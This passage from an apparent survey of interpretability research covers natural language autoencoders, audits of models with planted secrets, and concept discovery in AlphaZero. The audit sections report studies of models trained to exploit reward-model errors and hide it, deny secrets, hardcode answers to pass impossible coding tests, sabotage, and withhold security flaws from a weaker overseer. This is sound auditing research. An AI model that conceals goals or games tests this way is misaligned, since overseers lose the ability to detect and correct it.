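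What counts as awareness is also debatable. The flagged explanations include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A person can recognise that a question resembles an exam question without believing they are sitting an exam.

### Invented details

The explanation that correctly mentioned a rabbit also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Verbalizers often invent details like this. On a passage about Korean history, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims about the input text and check each one. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims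 were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens.

These results support the researchers' practice of reading the explanations for themes rather than details, trusting a specific claim more if it recurs over several tokens, checking what they can against the text, and confirming anything important with another method. But all the checked claims were about the input. Recurrence may be weaker evidence for claims about what the model is thinking, since a verbalizer could make the same mistake at every token.

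In one study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three open models with the same recipe and found that the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults both rose as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it.

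Yet the same explanations were informative enough that a judge model that saw only an explanation could pick out the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how an explanation can be informative despite its errors. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offers "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they convey that the text is giving someone's real name, and perhaps something about how it is spelled. Text like that can help a reconstructor even though it would mislead a person who believed it.

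### Picking out a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. In their example, a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half of this text. If so, someone could delete the second half, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score would hardly change.

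They want proof from an intervention that could have shown the explanation to be wrong, as the one in the Dallas experiment could have. They apply the same standard to the tests of evaluation awareness. They accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of benchmark questions, would respond to the same changes. This is a good objection to the comparison with real use and to the rewritten prompts. It is less convincing for steering, which didn't change the prompt's format. However, adding a direction derived from text about testing might lead a verbalizer to write about testing whatever the model believed.

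Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses and never claimed that a good reconstruction proves one. They checked each of their case studies with steering, attribution graphs or training data. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks work best in the cases that least need them. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme, but they may have no way to check a claim about a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion in a real product. Practising on models with planted secrets partly addresses this problem, and Anthropic has given verbalizers to auditing agents for this purpose.

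The edits to explanations are another partial answer, because in that case the text did lead to a prediction that could have failed. Changing "reward" to "penalty" should produce more odd numbers, and it did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the choice but not that it shows a belief about rewards, since a representation of the task's instructions would respond in the same way. They suggest making such edits routine. If changing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim, and readers should treat it as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim implies.

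Two studies have edited claims on a large scale, though without the steering. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) took explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and used the reconstructor to judge which of two texts better matched an activation. The activation's own explanation was scored as the better match in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. It was scored as the better match 60.2% of the time when compared with versions of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". This second result comes from only 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

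This fits the objection well, but the experiment assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released explanations for that model were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, where there is no reason to expect the original to do better. Denamganaï acknowledges that the assumption avoids, rather than solves, the problem of finding out what is true of an activation. The geometric evidence is harder to dismiss. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation.

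In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations of the same model and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. This is a minimum, because the test detected a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation was known to encode it. The reconstruction stayed accurate when the explanations were paraphrased but became much less accurate when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that most of the score comes from the general topic.

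Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, using false statements to pass information to each other. A reconstructor trained separately made far less use of the false statements. Researchers have found little sign of such a code when they paraphrase large autoencoders' explanations, but a faithful paraphrase preserves false statements, so the test might not detect the code.

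### Whether the text already gives it away

Someone who wants to know how a model interpreted a document could instead read the document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed on five tests that explanations become more informative over training, but they concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. Verbalizers are worth using only if they reveal something that the text doesn't, or at least something that the target model can't report when asked.

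Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for such cases in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) They chose facts that help to predict the next word but that an assistant rarely has reason to mention: a blogger's age, the period a prose passage dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or a verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on that document. For almost every wording, the model did better with the descriptions than with the document.

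So Qwen's activations seem to contain information that Qwen can't report from the text. This is latent knowledge in a fairly modest sense, because a better reader could still find the information in the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, and Bazzani and Mossing say these tests would not work on a model that capable.

A verbalizer's answer may also come from its own inferences rather than from what the target model knows. A verbalizer is a complete language model with extra training, so it might infer a writer's native language from a few traces in the activation even if the target had drawn no such conclusion. This is an old worry about powerful probes, and here the probe has as many weights as the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention this possibility, but speculate that a verbalizer has less room to draw new conclusions than a model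 rereading the whole text, because it sees only one activation.

Verbalizers have done less well at revealing why a model behaved as it did. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read the verbalizer's description of the activation at the final square and estimated whether the mark had misled Qwen. The researchers knew the answer because they had also asked the question without the mark. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), which found that verbalizers and several other tools were no better than reading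 the transcript for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Better verbalizers, and the cost of training them longer

Some of these failures may come from the design of the first autoencoders, which read one layer at one token. For some models with a secret word, the original verbalizer revealed the word more reliably from early layers than from the layer it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. They also added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Their verbalizer was better on most of their tests and made substantially fewer false claims. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague, writing descriptions like "academic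 event or presentation announcement".

More training of the ordinary kind didn't always help. Scores on every test rose sharply over the first 100 rounds. After that, the verbalizers kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at dating old prose and at naming the method a model had used to solve a maths problem without writing out the steps, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that because a description has limited space, details an auditor would want are replaced by others that reduce the reconstruction error more. Someone who used the fraction of variance explained to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a worse tool for some audits.

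Lek and colleagues changed the reward itself. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and a text correctly narrows it to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so a reconstructor that must make a single guess does no better with the text than without it, and the verbalizer earns no reward for a true and useful statement. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the text rules out up, so the verbalizer earns a reward. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, while false claims increased less and the writing had fewer faults. It still rewards any statement that helps to predict the activation, even a false one.

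## Audits of models with planted secrets

A verbalizer may produce a report that a model has a hidden goal, but nobody can check that report in an ordinary model. Researchers who plant a secret in a test model know the right answer, so they can score anyone who tries to find it. The people who tested probes on the quirky models described earlier knew what to look for. An auditor has a harder job, because they start with a model that may have something wrong with it and have to work out what.

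### Chocolate in the recipes

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which they trained a model to exploit mistakes in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers, who had not been told what was wrong with the model, tried to find out. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because people can't grade millions of replies. They train the reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. Because reward models make mistakes, a chatbot could learn to exploit them.

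Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from text that included invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper, supposedly by a group at Oxford. The paper claims that all reward models share 52 preferences. Some are harmless, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, but one is disfavoring replies that tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

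An auditor who chats with this model may well notice the chocolate. To find the hidden objective, the auditor must also discover why the chocolate is there and that the same reason explains dozens of otherwise unrelated oddities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique used in the game, and borrowed by later studies, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Marks and colleagues suspected that training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it says as the assistant.

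Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. That data included the invented documents, so an auditor who searched it for the right phrase would find a paper describing the model's behaviour. Few outside auditors have this access, and they can usually only question a model before its release.

### Replacing the teams with an agent

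People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same challenge to an agent. This agent is a language model that can chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools over many steps. In one investigation, the tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the target.

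The agent could find the hidden objective when its sparse autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the target model, but not when the invented documents were left out of the autoencoder's training text. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an indirect way to search those documents, which is much less useful than reading the secret from the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this shortcut in 2026 by training both a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to show in its report that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Auditors that could only chat with the target and use the verbalizer could win without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier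 tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the reply, and found an explanation that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, as it had features for particular habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it too had been trained on the invented documents. Its answers might therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. This would hardly matter to an auditor who only wants the secret, but it would weaken the result as evidence that verbalizers read activations accurately. If the weights alone supplied the answer, one would expect verbalizers trained on a later layer to mention reward models too. They often named individual habits but never mentioned reward models,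 which suggests that the activation contributed. So the audit's success depended on the choice of layer. The researchers chose theirs because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no such guide.

Agents with all the training data also did worse than agents with only the first-stage text. The agents with all the data assumed the fault came from the second stage and spent most of their searches there. Agents with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the verbalizer added nothing.

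### A second personality

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had the model review itself. They trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers and are turned on afterwards for the review. The review can't affect the answer, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like. The observer described earlier has a similar role.

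The method was tested on a copy of the auditing-game model built from Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the replies under review contained one of the invented habits.

| Reviewer | Replies with a habit caught | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Second personality | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The model itself revealed nothing because it had been trained not to. Ordinary Llama had not been trained on the fictional paper, so it could catch only replies that looked odd. The second personality sometimes named the habit. In one case, its answer was that its reward model favored replies that mention the populations of countries. The second personality had not learned this from its own training, which contained none of the invented habits. A version whose training also left out every topic related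 to exploiting rewards had the same average.

The result is good evidence that the model's weights hold the list of habits and that the right training can bring it out, but weaker evidence that the reviewer can identify why the model wrote a particular reply. A reviewer that has learned the list could flag any recipe with chocolate in it, even one a person had written. The best versions also reread the whole conversation with the extra weights switched on, which changes the activations. When Dietz and colleagues made the reviewer work from the activations the model had originally produced, the average fell to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. They trained each version only once.

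### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted smaller secrets, which made it easier to compare methods. They built three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on models of this kind.
- Another follows an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, and won't reveal what the instruction was.
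- The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, and denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that each model had its secret, by giving it tasks it could do well only by using the secret. They then used a much smaller language model as the auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the audited model, plus the output of a given method.

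The logit lens is the simplest of the methods that read internal states. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last activation into scores for the next word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had shown why this might work. When a model whose secret word was "smile" gave hints, the word became likely at around layers 30 to 37 and then disappeared before the output. Cywiński and colleagues found that both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in most settings when the model was answering ordinary questions. The same readings taken before the model learned the secret did not help, except that the model could already decode some of the hidden instructions at that stage.

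When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the most successful methods used only the model's text inputs and outputs. They began the model's reply, or the user's next message, and let the model continue it. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. It was much less effective for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that specific English word. Methods that read the model's internal states usually helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think they helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. In Chalmers's terms, the secret is a standing belief stored in the weights, and the model can refuse without activating it.

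In an earlier draft of the paper, the methods that read internal states had done much better on the secret-word model. Cywiński and colleagues later realised that this success was unrealistic. They had trained the model on little except its secret, which biased its activations towards the secret whatever it was doing. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made use of the changes that such training leaves behind. They ran the same prompt through a secret-word model and through the model it was made from, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to a verbalizer:

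Δ = *h*(trained model) − *h*(original model)

The method revealed the secret word in most cases, across 20 words in each of four models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user goes on to ask. An auditor could therefore find the word before the model had written anything. The location of these tokens also suggests that training had left the word in places where it served no purpose. The method was worse at recognising models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad advice. There, it beat a method that only questioned the models, but not the best existing ways of comparing two models' internal states.

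### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Each of these studies used only a few models, so a method might have done well because it suited one secret. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, to test this. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They made four models for each behaviour, planting it through example conversations or invented documents describing it, and then using weaker or stronger training to stop the model from confessing.

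The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and usually had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the results, averaged over all 56 models, were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
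| The same, with the target writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same, with the target continuing replies already begun | 51.6% |
| No tool | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The differences between tools are more informative than the percentages themselves, because allowing an agent ten guesses is generous. An agent that always included flattery among them would find one of the 14 behaviours without investigating anything.

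Tools that read or changed activations helped only with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and then received the weaker training against confession. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with such tools than without them. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

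Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, it never did so. Honesty steering made targets claim faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

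Internal evidence was sometimes enough to uncover the secret. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with two of the tools that only question the target. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well.

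### Secrets that nobody planted for the test

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that already withhold information. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse, change the subject or make false statements, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the models know the facts and have learned to suppress them.

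They wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They took the more than 1,500 correct facts from repeated answers by an uncensored OpenAI model and had a Google model verify them. The ground truth is less certain than in a model with a planted secret because it depends on agreement between two other companies' models.

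Three approaches most reliably produced true answers: having the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers on other subjects, and training it further on honesty in general. The strongest of these also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false statements. Writing the start of the model's reply also brought out more facts, as it had with most of the planted secrets.

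Detecting the false statements was easier than preventing them. When the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own answers, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on statements about unrelated subjects were similarly accurate and required less computation. Cooney and colleagues' detectors had done much worse on models trained to conceal things. But those models had learned to deny their secrets when questioned, while Qwen3 had apparently learned to give the approved account but not to call it true when reviewing its own answers.

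Whether these models are lying is also debatable, a problem Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised about evaluating lie detectors. A model that has read both the official account and the facts might give either one depending on how the question is worded, without believing one and saying the other.

### What a better test model would need

Methods that read a model's internal states probably find planted secrets more easily than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, which found that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. The correction to the secret-word models is a direct example. A goal that emerged gradually over a company's entire training process might be spread more widely. Methods that only question the model could find natural secrets more easily, because researchers deliberately train models with planted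 secrets not to confess, and a model with a natural secret may have had no such training. The censored models fit this pattern, but there are too few natural cases to say how general it is.

The tests are also unrealistic because the auditor usually knows there is something to find. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so an agent is never wrong to suspect one, whereas a real auditor also has to recognise a model with nothing wrong. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included such models when they tested Anthropic's own procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

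*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three requirements for a test model that withholds information. The model should withhold only information its overseer could not find independently, since otherwise it would be easy to catch. It should keep withholding that information when people question it or train it further. And it should still have the information, because an audit cannot be judged by its failure to recover something the model has forgotten. Earlier test models did not meet all three requirements.

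Finke and colleagues trained their own model to look for security flaws in computer code and report only those that a weaker model, standing in for the overseer, would also find. Before this training, the model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, and the overseer found about 8%. The overseer therefore can't tell that anything is missing. This resembles the last row of the diamond table, except that the researchers know the right answers, because the flaws come from published collections. They check that the model still recognises the hard flaws by looking for them in its written reasoning, which the overseer doesn't see. Attempts to extract the information worked much less well on their strongest model than on earlier ones, though they don't claim that every method would fail.

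Some secrets also vary from one prompt to the next. A model may recognise one request as a test but not another, so a single label for the whole model is not enough. The need for better labels is growing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it volunteered that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

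Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it thinks it is being tested, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. The symbol therefore labels each prompt by whether the model thinks it is a test. They tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the J-lens, and activation oracles. They had built all of these tools on the original model, which attached no meaning to the symbol, and none reliably did better than chance.

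The labels may explain part of the failure. Telling the model that it was being tested raised the rate of the symbol on one set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%, as it should. But on two sets of agent tasks, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3% of answers even when the prompt said that this was a test. On multiple-choice exam questions, it appeared almost every time even when the prompt didn't say so. The symbol therefore seems to depend as much on whether a prompt looks like an exam question as on whether the model believes it is being tested. That should have made it easier for the methods to succeed, since the exam format is visible in the prompt.

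## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what a method should find, but nobody can fully specify this in advance for AlphaZero. If AlphaZero knows something about chess that people don't, nobody can label examples of it to train a probe, and even a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) may not recognise it when a method finds it.

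### Testing for a concept people already have

The search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero grew out of a method for studying concepts people already know. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represented a concept as a direction in a network's activations, called a concept activation vector. To make one for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs them through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

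So far this is an ordinary linear probe. Kim and colleagues then used the direction to test whether stripes matter when the network recognises a zebra. For a zebra photograph with activation *h*, they computed:

*S* = [zebra score at (*h* + ε*v*) − zebra score at *h*] / ε

Here ε is a very small number, so *S* is positive if making the activation slightly more stripe-like raises the network's score for "zebra". Their measure, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9, however large or small the effects are.

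Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. Dots had seemed important for recognising zebras in InceptionV1, the network with the V-shape neuron, but that result failed the test.

They also checked the method against a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, so that a network could learn to recognise the object or to read the word. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it had learned, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people tried to work out the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. These participants were right 52% of the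 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to explore many sequences of moves before choosing a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human concepts in the network alone.

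Conventional chess programs contain formulas for ideas such as king safety, which gave the researchers a convenient source of labels. They took the formulas from one such program, Stockfish 8, and added more than a hundred concepts of their own. They then trained linear probes on every layer, at many stages of AlphaZero's training, to predict each concept's value in positions from human games. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, then improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off.

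McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's result using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that gave the best predictions were close to the piece values beginners learn. More subtle ideas, such as king safety, began to matter later. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood what the pieces were worth, and that later versions improved mainly in judging attacks on the king.

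McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these probes show correlation, not causation. The probes also became less informative as AlphaZero got stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network at first, then harder as training continued. The researchers also used an algorithm to split the activations into recurring patterns without any labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. That network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers.

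The later layers may contain ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that the probes miss, as happened when researchers labelled Othello discs black and white. Some of what a network has learned may be only habit. McGrath and colleagues give the example of the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which many experts consider two replies equally good. Of four networks trained separately, two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two gave the other a probability almost as high.

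### A direction that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to grandmasters. They presented the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and later published it in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

The researchers selected positions using AlphaZero's own moves instead of human labels. They started with two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points above the other, so the stronger should score about 61% in games between them. They kept positions where the two versions chose different moves, because the better move probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

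In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* that tells the preferred line from a rejected one. If *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activation *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the rejected line, they wanted:

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Among the directions that meet this condition, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This pushes most entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. A list of zeros also meets the condition, so any practical search has to exclude it. For plans that prevent something from happening, they reversed the inequality.

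Suppose activations have only three numbers, and the activation is (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) for the rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) separates them, with a score of 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected line. The direction (0, 0, −1) also separates them, with scores of −1 and −3. A second rejected line with the activation (2, 1, 0) would rule out (0, 0, −1), because that line's score would be 0, higher than the preferred line's −1. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

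The researchers searched for concepts in two of the network's later layers, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more information than human games. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The raw inputs showed almost no difference (728 and 730), so a wider range of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the gap.

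### Two filters

Many directions found this way represent a known idea or apply to only one position. To test whether a direction was useful beyond one position, Schut and colleagues looked for its prototypes, other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They then tried to teach the concept it represented to another network.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of a concept's prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the student learned faster from its prototypes than from the random positions, which removed 97.6% of the concepts.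 For the concepts they show in detail, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

The student that studied prototypes also did better on random positions than the student that studied random positions. Studying prototypes evidently taught it something general about good chess as well as the particular concept, which makes it harder to interpret what people later learned from the prototypes.

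The second filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main directions along which activations vary in human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the first *k* directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 initial concepts would survive both filters.

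A high score means a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. It doesn't show that no human knows the concept, since a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. The comparison probably also favours AlphaZero somewhat, because the researchers found the vectors in positions from its games.

### A detour by a bishop

One concept that passed both filters appears in an early-game position with White to move. The grandmaster who studied it wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece towards the centre. AlphaZero chose g5 instead. Black then advances a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

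The resulting position is the one the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black's pawn is now on h6, which makes Black's king more vulnerable after it castles. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count (nine points for six), and continue developing pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better off with the pawn on h6, but would lose if the pawn were not there.

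In another position for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and called the pawn advance "not natural" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The grandmaster solved none of four positions for this concept before studying AlphaZero's answers, and two of four new ones afterwards.

What the two positions have in common is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. Many strong moves fit that description, so a player could hardly use it to decide when the concept applies. It would be hard to meet Leo Gao's test for dictionary entries here, which is that someone should be able to state when an entry activates. The researchers also charted how the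 concept relates to ones people have already named, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. They think the individual ideas are familiar but the way AlphaZero combines them is new.

### Four champions and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, and nobody told them what the concepts were. The study had three phases:

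1. The player tried to find the best continuation in four positions for each concept.
2. The player saw the same positions again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player tried four new positions for each concept.

The researchers assigned positions to the first and third phases at random. Each player saw between 36 and 48 positions, counting repeats. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

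| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 positions (25%) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

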